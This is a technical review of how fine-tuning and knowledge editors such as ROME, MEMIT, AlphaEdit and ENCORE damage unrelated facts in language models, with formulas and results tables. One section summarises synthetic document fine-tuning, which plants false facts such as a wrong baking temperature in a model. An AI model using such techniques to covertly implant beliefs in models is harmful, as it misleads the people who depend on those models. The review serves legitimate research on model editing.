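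They measured this leakage, which they call priming, as a ratio averaged over the test prompts:

priming = average of P(keyword after training) ÷ P(keyword before training)

Of eight properties measured before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword at its position in the text. Priming was substantial when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very slight when it was higher. The pattern appeared in three model families (PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama), and presenting a text three times, 20 batches apart, was enough to produce it.

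The researchers also found the relationship among the 110 texts for each keyword. Those texts share the same test prompts and starting probabilities, so the relationship there can't be explained by the score being a ratio, which gives a word that starts out rare more room to rise.

But a surprising text need not contradict anything, since scrambled words can make a keyword very improbable without asserting anything. Priming can also occur without the loss of a fact. If the probability of "vermilion" rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still answer that sand is brown. Sun and colleagues show cases in which the keyword displaced an answer the model had given high probability, but they don't count lost facts. The leakage was also much weaker on prompts with a different theme, such as jobs or countries after a text about a color, which would fit damage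 to similar facts better than general damage.

In the study's most informative experiment, the researchers tried to make the keyword less surprising while keeping the claim. They had a language model rewrite the 48 texts that had caused the most priming so that each led up to its keyword gradually. One text claimed that ripe bananas are mainly vermilion. The rewritten version first called them "a bright red-orange color" and then added that vermilion was the more accurate word. Priming fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

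The rewritten text contradicts what the model knows about bananas as much as the original did, so if contradiction alone determined the leakage, the rewriting shouldn't have reduced it. But the test tracks only the keyword. The surprising word may now be "red-orange", and the model may have begun to call sand red-orange instead. Without a measurement of how often it does so, it is hard to tell how much of the leakage went away and how much shifted to the new word.

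Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism. They suspected that a surprising text causes more priming because the model has to change more to learn it, since raising a probability from one in 100,000 to nearly one requires a larger change than raising it from one in ten. Priming rose along with memorization during the first five steps of training in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

### Damage from facts that contradict nothing

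Contradiction may add to the damage, but it isn't necessary for it. Training on McCloskey and Cohen's true sums and on Kaplan and colleagues' invented places caused heavy forgetting, though neither involved contradiction. *EPS mid-career prize*, a review of how people learn words, describes the same problem in a trained network that recognizes spoken words, where teaching it a single new word would overwrite other words that depend on the same connections.

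Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, provide a useful test with a language model. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts of five kinds, such as the mothers of fictional people. The model first memorized pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, then learned from ordinary questions what the symbol stood for. The researchers also tested it on real facts of ten unrelated kinds, including record labels and official languages, at several learning rates:

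| Learning rate | Invented facts right (multiple choice) | Unrelated real facts right (multiple choice) | Unrelated real facts right (free answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71% | 17% |
| 0.0000005 | 5% | 70% | 31% |
| 0.000001 | 23% | 68% | 28% |
| 0.000003 | 91% | 55% | 26% |
| 0.000005 | 94% | 56% | 22% |
| 0.000008 | 95% | 41% | 13% |

In the multiple-choice test, which offered 100 possible answers, training at the highest learning rate lowered the model's score on unrelated facts by 30 points, even though nothing it had learned contradicted them. That score was 14 points lower at the highest rate than at the third-lowest, although the model learned almost nothing extra. A comparison between two kinds of update can therefore be badly misleading if their learning rates differ, even when both updates succeed equally well.

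In the last column, however, where the model wrote its own answers, its accuracy on unrelated facts rose at every rate except the highest. Most likely, the training had taught it to answer such questions directly, which hid some of the damage. Even by this measure, the highest rate did the most harm.

### Twenty invented facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught the same set of facts in different ways to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. Another language model invented the facts, most of which conflict with ordinary knowledge. One is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. No model has an earlier answer about Zorvathine, but the claim contradicts what models have learned about metals.

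The researchers taught the model 20 such facts in sequence, training a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting the next. In one method, which they call repeated statement training, they trained the model on the same statement repeatedly in two fixed formats. In the other, they trained it on 24 varied examples of the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a practical situation, and contrasts with the common belief that the fact contradicts.

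After the twentieth fact, they asked questions about the other 19. Some questions only required the model to recall a fact, perhaps in different words. Others required it to reason from a fact, for example to work out how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid, or whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer counted as correct only if it reached the right conclusion.

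The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly with repeated statements and 46 per cent with varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3 and 37 per cent, so the difference doesn't depend on a particular set of facts.

An obvious explanation is that the varied examples taught each fact better, so that it lasted longer. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues varied the training of earlier and later facts separately. They taught the model one fact by either method, followed by ten more facts by either method, and repeated this for 24 starting facts with three random seeds each. These are the shares of questions about the starting fact that the model still answered correctly:

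| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Starting fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the starting fact made no clear difference. Teaching the ten later facts with varied examples raised retention by 37.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 29 to 46). So the varied examples made learning the next fact less destructive, rather than making a fact learned from them harder to lose.

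This is strong evidence against contradiction as the whole explanation. The later facts conflicted with the model's knowledge to the same degree in both columns, but the damage was very different. The repeated condition also resembles Clemente and colleagues' training, which presented each sentence 20 times in a single wording. Among repeated-statement facts on which the model failed every question, 69 per cent of the wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Such a model may well answer a question about Zorvathine with material from whatever it learned last. Narrow training could produce this error with any kind of fact.

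But the experiment doesn't show that contradiction is harmless. Nearly all the facts conflicted with what the model knew, so there was no set of non-conflicting facts to compare them with. The varied examples also explicitly contrasted the new fact with the usual rule, which is close to Clemente and colleagues' recommendation to give the model both versions and some context. O'Neill and colleagues didn't repeat the retention test without these contrasts, so part of the benefit could come from examples that handle the contradiction better.

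Another problem is that 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on different examples, because steps on the same sentence tend to reinforce one another. Varied examples may therefore protect old facts mainly by changing the weights less.

As in the 2025 study, the tracked facts were ones the model had just learned. The only check on older abilities was a set of 100 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and following formats. Accuracy on these fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent after the model learned 20 facts from varied examples, the gentler method. Most of these questions don't test stored facts directly, so the drop probably reflects some general loss of ability as well as lost knowledge.

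O'Neill and colleagues also tried to keep successive updates from interfering with one another. They used a form of LoRA that penalizes overlap between the inputs that each new addition responds to and those that earlier additions respond to. The penalty cut the measured overlap by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts hardly changed, at 46.7 per cent with the penalty and 44.4 per cent without. However, the overlap was already below 1 per cent without the penalty, so there was little to remove.

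### How far training moves the model

If contradiction and narrow training both do harm by moving the model further from its original state, one measure of distance might account for both. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes such a measure. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Reinforcement learning taught new tasks about as well as fine-tuning did and caused much less forgetting.

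To find out why, the researchers used a small network that labeled images of handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could be right in many ways, some close to what it already did and others far from it. The researchers measured this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs before and after training, on the new task only. They measured forgetting on a separate task, recognizing items of clothing.

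The divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and the two training methods fell on the same curve. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Because the training method was unchanged, this is good evidence that the choice of labels matters. In a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, the divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation.

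The same measure shows why a contradiction might be worse than a novel fact. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cities, and training ends with Glasgow at 99 per cent and the other 999 cities sharing the remaining 1 per cent equally. If the model started with no preference, at 0.1 per cent for each city, then:

divergence ≈ 0.999 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.00001) ≈ 4.6

If it started with Ankara at 99 per cent and the rest shared equally, then:

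divergence ≈ 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.00001) ≈ 11.4

By this measure, the contradiction moves the model about two and a half times as far, even though both edits end with the same answer. An even-or-odd task can have a solution close to the original model, but an edit to "Glasgow" can't, because it requires one specific answer to which the model assigns a very low probability. Contradiction would then cause damage, but only because it requires a bigger change. A novel fact that required an equally big change should be just as harmful.

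It is uncertain how well this applies to facts. Shenfeld and colleagues studied skills and measured forgetting with general benchmarks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost performance across several models, methods and datasets. In its comparison of two kinds of fine-tuning, a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the size of the weight change, which worried O'Neill and colleagues, didn't consistently predict forgetting, so matching two updates by that size may not be enough to make them comparable.

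The results from O'Neill and colleagues only partly fit the idea. They tried distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the new fact in its prompt. The model's retention of earlier facts was 27 to 31 per cent when it learned from its own answers and 13 per cent when it learned from answers the copy had written, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues. But plain training on varied examples did better than either, at 46 per cent, even though the model hadn't written the answers it used.

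### False facts taught through many documents

Some researchers plant false facts through much broader training. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they have one language model write many documents that treat the false fact as true, then fine-tune another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this technique with false facts ranging from cakes baking at 450 °F, instead of 350 °F, to gravity following an inverse cube law.

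Llama 70B Instruct used many of these facts when reasoning about related questions. After learning the false baking temperature, for example, it took the hotter ovens into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In another test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave 450 °F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Models whose weights were edited directly mostly failed to use such facts in related reasoning.

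Plausibility made a large difference. Planted facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states could usually tell planted falsehoods from true statements. It failed on several of the most plausible falsehoods, which described invented events dated near the end of the model's training data. This fits the idea that contradicting general patterns matters more than replacing a single answer. The baking temperature presumably replaced an answer the model already had, and it still took hold.

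These models could evidently still reason about budgets and argue with an opponent, so contradicting one of their beliefs hadn't ruined them the way ten sentences ruined GPT-2 small. This evidence is only indirect, because Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply the false facts took hold, and their summary doesn't include a count of unrelated facts lost. Training of this kind does have effects outside its subject. Researchers can tell what the training documents were about by comparing the model's activations before and after training on the first few words of random text. If they add that difference back to the activations, the model writes text resembling those documents. So even broad training seems to leave a bias that unrelated prompts share, though this alone doesn't show whether the model loses any facts.

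### An experiment that would separate the causes

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to give false answers to 2,000 real questions. Before training, it had reliably answered 30 per cent of them correctly. Afterward, it gave the false answer to 66 per cent of those questions and 56 per cent of the rest. Existing knowledge didn't obviously make the falsehoods harder to learn, which is at odds with the slower learning that Clemente and colleagues saw. But both groups of questions were part of the same training run, so we can't tell which group damaged any other knowledge.

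A better experiment would use statements that contradict what one copy of a model has learned and are new to another copy. An experimenter could train two copies on 1,000 facts each about invented places. One copy would learn that Bergadena is in Greece, and the other would learn about a different place instead. The experimenter would then train both on the statement that Bergadena is in Peru, using the same sentences, order and learning rate. Only the first copy would have anything to unlearn. A third copy that had learned "Peru" from the start would show how much damage comes from training on a familiar statement. The experimenter would then test all three copies on real facts that the original model answered correctly, using both a random sample and a set about real places.

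The experiment should use 10, 100 and 1,000 statements to supply the control that the 2025 study lacks, and it should use both repeated sentences and varied examples. To test fit with general patterns separately from contradiction, the statements could put some places with Greek-sounding names in Greece and others in Peru. Each group could include some places for which the model already gave a location and some for which it did not.

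The experimenter should record the damage throughout training and plot it against edit success and against the divergence on the edited prompts. There are then three main possibilities:

- If the copies lose equally many facts at the same edit success, the gap in the 2025 study came from something other than contradiction.
- If the contradicted copy loses more at the same edit success, but all the copies fall on one curve when plotted against divergence, contradiction does harm by requiring a larger change.
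- If the contradicted copy loses more even at the same divergence, contradiction does some harm of its own.

Even this design is flawed, because a copy that has already learned about Bergadena may represent the name more like a real city, which would increase its overlap with real places. The experimenter would need to measure that overlap before the update, and could reduce the difference between the copies by teaching the other one an unrelated fact about Bergadena, such as its founding year.

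## Damage from editors that compute the weight change directly

ROME and MEMIT compute the change to the weights with a formula. This avoids most of the complications of fine-tuning, where the damage can depend on the learning rate, the number of passes and the variety of the training text. The formula includes a term for protecting other facts, but models still lose unrelated facts, especially after many edits, and the algebra shows where the protection is weak.

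### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Both editors change only the second weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, the one that maps a key to a value. For example, an experimenter might want to change the model's stored location for Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

The experimenter first chooses which layers to edit, and ROME edits only one. To choose the layers for MEMIT, Meng and colleagues repeated on GPT-J their experiment of restoring single internal states, but with the feed-forward parts disabled to measure how much the recovery depended on them. Disabling them made a large difference up to layer 8 and less after that, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8.

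Next, the editor computes a key for the subject. It runs the model on "Gazi University" after several random openings, records the numbers that enter the second grid at the last fragment of the name, and averages them across the openings. This keeps the key from depending too much on one context.

The editor then searches for a value that produces the new answer, keeping the weights fixed. It uses gradient descent, the method of small corrections used in ordinary training, to adjust the internal state at the end of "Gazi University" until the model continues the sentence with "Glasgow".

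ROME writes the result into a single layer. MEMIT computes the state needed after layer 8 and divides the required change among six layers, 3 through 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change. Because this alters the input to every later layer, MEMIT measures how much of the change is still missing, and layer 4 then supplies a fifth of that remainder. The process repeats until layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

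What remains is to find the weight change for each layer. In symbols:

- W is the layer's current grid, and Δ is the change to it.
- K₁ holds the keys of the edited subjects, one per column, and V₁ holds the values they should return.
- K₀ holds the keys of everything else the layer stores.
- R = V₁ − W K₁ is the error on the new facts before the edit.

MEMIT chooses the Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

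‖Δ K₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ) K₁ − V₁‖²

The double bars with a square mean the sum of all the squared entries. The first term measures how far the edit moves the outputs for old keys, and the second measures how far the new facts still are from their wanted values. At the minimum, the slope of the sum is zero, which gives:

Δ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = R K₁ᵀ

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ

ROME has the same first term but requires the new fact to come out exactly right. For one key k₁ with error e, the solution is:

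Δ = e (C₀⁻¹k₁)ᵀ ÷ (k₁ᵀ C₀⁻¹ k₁)

In the simple linear memory, the edit was e k₁ᵀ. The edit here also has the factor C₀⁻¹, which makes it smaller along directions that many old keys share.

### Protection on average

Nobody has a list of all the keys in a language model, so K₀ is unknown. But the formulas need only C₀, which Meng and colleagues estimate by running a sample of text through the model, averaging k kᵀ over the keys that appear, and multiplying the average by a constant, typically 15,000. The constant sets the weight of the old facts relative to the new ones.

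This protects old facts as a group, but an edit can still damage any one of them. Suppose the sample has 100,000 keys. An edit that moves every output by 0.01 adds 100,000 × 0.01², or 10, to the first term. An edit that moves ten outputs by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged also adds 10. The formula penalizes both edits equally, but the first might not change any answers, while the second could change ten.

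Facts with unusual keys are most exposed. Suppose each key has only two numbers, and C₀ is 100 for the first direction and 1 for the second, because old facts mostly use the first. The experimenter edits a fact whose key is (0.6, 0.8). This is how far two other facts move, as a share of the edit's error:

| Key of the other fact | Simple linear edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the common direction | 0.60 | 0.01 |
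| (0, 1), in the rare direction | 0.80 | 1.24 |

ROME almost completely protects the first fact, but it changes the second more than an edit with no protection would. This happens because the edit has to act on some part of the key, and ROME minimizes the total damage to the sample by acting on the part that few sampled keys share.

A text sample presumably mentions popular subjects far more often than obscure ones, so obscure subjects count for less in the formula. The formula also ignores how far the right answer was ahead of the alternatives, so an edit can still make the model answer wrongly where that lead was small.

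Even so, average protection can work fairly well when an experimenter makes all the edits at once. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J and then tested it on randomly chosen unrelated questions:

| Method | Edit success | Success on reworded prompts | Unrelated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
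| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, one batch | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

Random questions can miss local damage, but ROME's fall from 27.0 to 0.9 per cent clearly shows damage. The comparison doesn't show that MEMIT has a much better formula, because the two methods also differed in whether the edits were applied all at once or in sequence.

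### Hundreds of edits to one model

Gupta and colleagues (2024) made the comparison fairer by having MEMIT edit one fact at a time, as ROME does. ROME had broken GPT-J after 100 to 1,000 edits. In a run of 2,000 MEMIT edits, sudden forgetting began only after about 1,400. The study used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now old models.

They also tested whether new edits erased earlier ones. Each edit concerned a different subject, so new edits did not contradict old ones. With both methods, the model lost earlier edits gradually and then many at once, but during the gradual phase it lost about a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME. Part of MEMIT's advantage may come from weaker editing, because some of its edits failed from the start, whereas nearly all of ROME's worked until the sudden loss.

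General ability didn't always decline at the same time as factual recall. Under MEMIT, GPT-J largely kept its scores on the classification tasks. GPT-2 XL got gradually worse and lost the ability to spot paraphrases long before its sudden collapse.

In both methods, the edited weights moved steadily away from their original values and then jumped. Gupta and colleagues suggest that layers are trained to work together, so a layer that has changed too much produces outputs that later layers can no longer use.

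With ROME, they traced the jump to individual edits, which they called disabling edits. A disabling edit immediately ruined even a fresh copy of the model. On average, it moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. By contrast, the facts that triggered MEMIT's collapse were harmless when they were edited first.

*Rebuilding ROME*, a follow-up from the same year by Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, traced the collapses caused by disabling edits to the program that implemented ROME. ROME's formula uses the key k₁ several times, and the program used the averaged key in some places and the key from a single prompt in others. If the two keys differ enough, the formula's divisor can come close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous. Using the same key throughout prevents this, so Gupta and colleagues' earlier conclusion that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation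 of ROME was largely wrong.

R-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, prevents the sudden collapses from single edits but not the gradual damage. Llama-2-7b still collapsed when edited with R-ROME in the test by Thede and colleagues.

### AlphaEdit's projection

If average protection is too weak, an editor could instead leave every sampled fact exactly unchanged. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this by restricting edits to directions orthogonal to every stored key.

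To find such directions, take any direction u of length 1 and add up its squared overlaps with all the sampled keys:

‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀ K₀K₀ᵀ u = uᵀ C₀ u

If this is zero, no sampled key has any overlap with u. A standard calculation splits C₀ into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue equal to its sum of squared overlaps. AlphaEdit collects the directions whose eigenvalue is zero as the columns of a grid, Û, and forms the projection:

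P = Û Ûᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps the part that lies along the unused directions and removes everything else. For the sampled keys nothing is left, so P K₀ = 0. If the editor multiplies its weight change by P before applying it, then:

(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀ + Δ (P K₀) = W K₀

The outputs for the sampled keys stay exactly the same, however large Δ is. AlphaEdit can therefore drop MEMIT's term for old facts. It chooses the Δ that minimizes:

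‖(W + ΔP) K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP Kₚ‖²

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ. The solution is:

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so the editor has to compute it only once.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 CounterFact edits, in 20 batches of 100. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024:

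| Editor | Edit success | Success on reworded prompts | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit also kept the model's scores on six general language tasks near their original level for 3,000 edits, while the other methods' scores were close to zero after 2,000. Its improvement over MEMIT in neighborhood score was smaller on the older models. On GPT-J, the score was 75.5 per cent with AlphaEdit and 63.6 per cent with MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, it was 66.4 per cent with AlphaEdit and 60.5 per cent with MEMIT.

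These improvements are large, but well short of what the algebra implies. Llama 3 8B would still have scored about 89.5 per cent if the edits had left neighboring facts untouched, but its score fell by more than 21 points.

### Why the projection leaks

The proof covers only the keys in the sample, which AlphaEdit normally takes from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Sampling more facts isn't enough to fix this. In the feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B, each key has 14,336 numbers, so the keys together can span at most 14,336 independent directions. A sample of 100,000 varied keys will generally use all of them, at least slightly, which leaves no unused direction for an edit. With a small enough sample, some directions would look unused, but perhaps only because the sample lacked the facts that use them.

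In practice, AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. P K₀ is then only close to zero, and each edit slightly disturbs even the sampled facts. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, call this knowledge leakage and measure it as the total movement of the outputs for old keys:

leakage = ‖(W + Δ) K₀ − V₀‖

V₀ holds the outputs before any edits. On Llama 3 8B, leakage under AlphaEdit grew over the course of 2,000 edits and was often larger than under MEMIT. MEMIT has no projection but keeps its penalty for disturbing old facts.

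The sampled facts hardly move, but a fact that the sample missed can move much more. Suppose the edited key has length 1, but only a part of length 0.1 lies in the directions that the projection allows. The edit can use only that part, so the weight change must be ten times as strong as it would be without the projection. If a missed fact's key has the same part, its output moves by 10 × 0.1 = 1 times the error that the edit corrects, which is as far as the edited fact's output moves.

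AlphaEdit limits the size of the change, which restrains such strong edits but leaves the new fact only partly written. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that the projection can weaken an edit, particularly when the edit's key overlaps heavily with the directions that existing keys use most. Familiar subjects may therefore be the hardest to edit this way.

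It is also unclear how much of AlphaEdit's success comes from the projection. Liu and colleagues often found more leakage with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, but Fang and colleagues reported a better neighborhood score for AlphaEdit after the same number of edits to the same model. Total movement may not reliably predict which answers change, or other parts of the method, such as the limit on the size of the change, may account for much of its success. *FisherEdit* (2026) treats this as an open question and tests the projection, the strength of that limit and the eigenvalue threshold separately.

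The published scores reproduce well. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original program on Llama 3 8B and got a neighborhood score of 69.0 per cent and an edit success rate of 99.3 per cent. They then continued to 10,000 edits, testing the model after every thousand. The model remained stable up to 3,000 edits, as in the original paper, but got worse after about 5,000.

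The method also worked less consistently on the newer models Suresh and Hariharan tried, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 families. Editing lowered Llama 3.2 1B's neighborhood score from 85.1 to 60.0 per cent. They attribute the uneven results to differences in the models' design. Phi-3, for example, merges some weight matrices that are separate in the models the program was written for. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on reading and common-sense questions and weakened the models' refusals on a safety test.

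### Growing weights

All of these editors increase the norm of the grids they edit (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and this growth is one cause of the collapse. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits in batches of 100 and found that the norm rose with every update. In Llama 3 8B, the norms of the edited grids grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and to about twice with AlphaEdit. The grids in other layers stayed the same.

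Larger weights produce larger outputs, which can outweigh what the other layers add to the running state. In the unedited model, layer 8's output made up about 1 per cent of the total size of all the layers' outputs. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7 per cent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent with MEMIT. The five layers that MEMIT edited together accounted for 85 per cent of the total.

An edit can succeed because the edited layer overrides what the rest of the model contributes, which Gupta and colleagues call "importance hacking". But the model relies on those other contributions to answer unrelated questions. Unlike with key overlap, an unrelated fact can fail even if its own stored value hasn't changed, because that value has become too small a part of the final state.

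The growth in norms may also compound as edits accumulate. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an enlarged layer returns longer values and the next edit builds its target from them, so the target also tends to be longer. The paper's remedy is to tie the length of each new value to a fixed reference taken from the original model.

Gupta and colleagues found a second problem, that the search for the new value continued long after the new answer became the model's first choice. The unedited Llama 3 8B gave correct CounterFact answers an average probability of 49 per cent. After an edit, the new answer's probability averaged 75 per cent with AlphaEdit, 77 with MEMIT and 99 with EMMET, a version of ROME that can edit in batches. When the researchers stopped the search as soon as the new answer was the most probable one after every opening, the average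 fell to between 33 and 61 per cent.

To limit norm growth, they added a third term to MEMIT's objective:

λₚ‖Δ K₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ) K₁ − V₁‖² + λₙ‖Δ‖²

The constants λₚ and λₙ set how much the editor should avoid disturbing old facts and how much it should avoid changing the weights at all. The solution becomes:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λₚC₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The new part, λₙI, puts a minimum cost on every direction. Without it, a direction that almost no sampled key uses is nearly free, so the editor can make a huge change there. ENCORE, the full method, combines this limit with early stopping of the search. These are the scores on Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits:

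| Editor | Edit success | Success on reworded prompts | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| MEMIT with norm limit | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| ENCORE | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7% | 63.4% | 52.9% |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4% | 82.1% | 56.5% |
| EMMET | 85.0% | 75.1% | 49.1% |
| EMMET with early stopping | 93.0% | 86.1% | 55.7% |

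All three columns compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that produced noise would score about 50 per cent in each. MEMIT's scores are almost exactly that, so a neighborhood score of 51 doesn't mean that half of the neighboring facts survived.

ENCORE kept the model's scores on six general language tasks at about their original level, a major improvement on MEMIT. But its neighborhood score is only 10 points above chance, while the unedited model scored 89.5 per cent in the tests by Fang and colleagues. A model can evidently keep its general abilities while losing much of its knowledge about subjects similar to the edited ones. The claim that ENCORE allows 10,000 edits without degrading the model is therefore misleading about factual knowledge, although it is fair about general ability.

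Limiting norm growth helped, which is fairly good evidence that the growth causes damage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because limiting the weight change also reduces damage that arises from key overlap or any other cause. The benefit for neighboring facts also varied. On Llama 2 7B, ENCORE raised edit success from 81.0 to 92.6 per cent but left the neighborhood score almost unchanged, at 60.4 per cent against MEMIT's 61.0. The norm limit helped much less when Gupta and colleagues added it to AlphaEdit or EMMET.

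### Remembering earlier edits

Another repair is to include the keys of all earlier edits in each new calculation. For the edit at step t, with key kₜ and error rₜ, MEMIT's formula becomes:

Δₜ = rₜ kₜᵀ (kₜkₜᵀ + Σ kₛkₛᵀ + λC₀)⁻¹

The sum runs over all earlier edits, and C₀ here stands for the sampled keys. Without the sum, the editor computes each edit as if it were the first, so edits with similar keys repeatedly push the weights in the same directions. Including the sum penalizes changes in directions that earlier edits have used, so a new edit works mainly through the part of its key that earlier edits' keys don't share.

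This protects the earlier edits, but Liu and colleagues found that it also preserved general ability. They proved that the total weight change is smaller when the editor retains past keys, provided no two edits push the weights in opposing directions. They then tested on Llama 3 8B whether other ways of restraining the weights worked as well. Doubling MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old facts, adding random keys instead of the real ones, and discarding the smallest entries of each update all slowed the growth of the weight change somewhat, but noticeably reduced edit success. So the directions the editor avoids seem to matter, as well as how far the weights move overall.

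In a simple linear memory whose keys and target values never change, using this formula with the full sum to add facts one at a time gives exactly the same weights as adding them all in one batch. In a real model, both keys and target values can change, because edits to one layer change the keys in later layers, and the editor searches for each new value in a model that earlier edits have already altered.

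In practice, batch editing still far outperforms leading sequential methods. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared them on Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that batch editing remained effective with 10,000 CounterFact edits. A developer who can collect updates is therefore better off applying them together to a clean copy of the model.

Liu and colleagues' BetaEdit combines several of these repairs. It keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old facts, to limit the disturbance that the projection doesn't block. It also keeps a record of earlier edits and recomputes the projection about every 1,000 edits to cover them, because recomputing it after each edit would be too slow. *EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the projection as edits accumulate, but has to approximate it because the set of keys to protect keeps growing.

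Liu and colleagues tested BetaEdit on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and report that it still worked after 10,000 edits. Their test was stricter than the usual one because the right answer had to be the model's top prediction. Unedited Qwen3-4B-Instruct got only about 14 per cent of the neighboring facts right by this standard. With several earlier editors, its accuracy had fallen to zero by 5,000 CounterFact edits, for edited and neighboring facts alike.

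*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that a group of editors able to withstand unusually long runs of edits share a normalization step. According to its analysis, this step brings successive weight changes closer to perpendicular and keeps their norms stable. Over a long run, the total change grows much more slowly when the individual changes are perpendicular than when they point in the same direction.

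## Which facts are damaged in models of 2026

Most experiments on counterfactual edits have used models released between 2019 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested four open models from 2026: Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba, and Gemma-4-31B-it from Google. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

Researchers wanted to find out which facts a model is most likely to lose when someone edits a different one. The damage was often severe but varied widely. After a batch of 100 edits, Qwen3.5-9B failed about 90 per cent of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly. Gemma lost only 9 per cent in one of its two tests.

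### A graph of linked facts

Zhang and colleagues measure how close each fact is to the edited one using *FACTPROP*, their graph of 432,562 verified facts connecting 100,015 entities. They started with a few reliable facts, such as that Mojang Studios developed Minecraft. A language model then proposed facts about every entity they reached, and they kept the ones that Wikidata confirmed. The graph contains somewhat fewer separate facts than the total suggests, because 75,357 of its links are inverses, which presumably restate a fact in the opposite direction.

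Two facts are neighbors in the graph if they share an entity. If the edit is a false claim about who developed Minecraft, a fact one link away might be that Mojang Studios is based in Stockholm, and a fact two links away might be that Stockholm is in Sweden. Neither fact depends on who developed Minecraft, so the edit should not change the model's answers about them.

### Up to 1,300 adjustments for one falsehood

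Each edit replaced a true answer with a plausible false one. The 150 questions about each edited fact were rewordings of 30 basic forms, all with the same false answer. The researchers used these questions and the 500 on other subjects to train a LoRA adapter for two of the weight matrices in the model's attention layers.

Training a model on one false fact could take about 1,300 weight adjustments, with four questions per adjustment and up to eight passes through the material. That is twice as many as Clemente and colleagues used for 1,000 contradictions. Many runs may have been shorter, because training stopped early if the error became very small.

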